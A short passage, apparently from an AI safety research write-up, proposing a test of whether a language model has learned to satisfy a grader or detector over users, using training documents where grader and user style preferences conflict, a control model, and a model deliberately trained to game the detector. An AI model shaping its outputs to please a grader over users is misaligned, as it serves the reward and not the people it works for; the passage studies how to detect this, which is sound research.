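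For a larger model, the designer could write one set of documents in which the puzzle grader rewards numbered steps while users want plain prose, and another set in which these preferences are reversed. The style should be one the real detector ignores, because training may otherwise have already pushed its use close to 100 percent, leaving little room for a gap. The designer would run the same test on the control, since a gap that also appears there did not come from the concept reward. Running it on a model deliberately trained to satisfy the detector would show whether the test works.

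Even a reliable version would miss some changes of objective. A model that has learned to write in a careful style purely out of habit would keep doing so whatever it believed about the grader, so its gap would be zero. Comparing the probe's score with the checker's would still reveal the problem.
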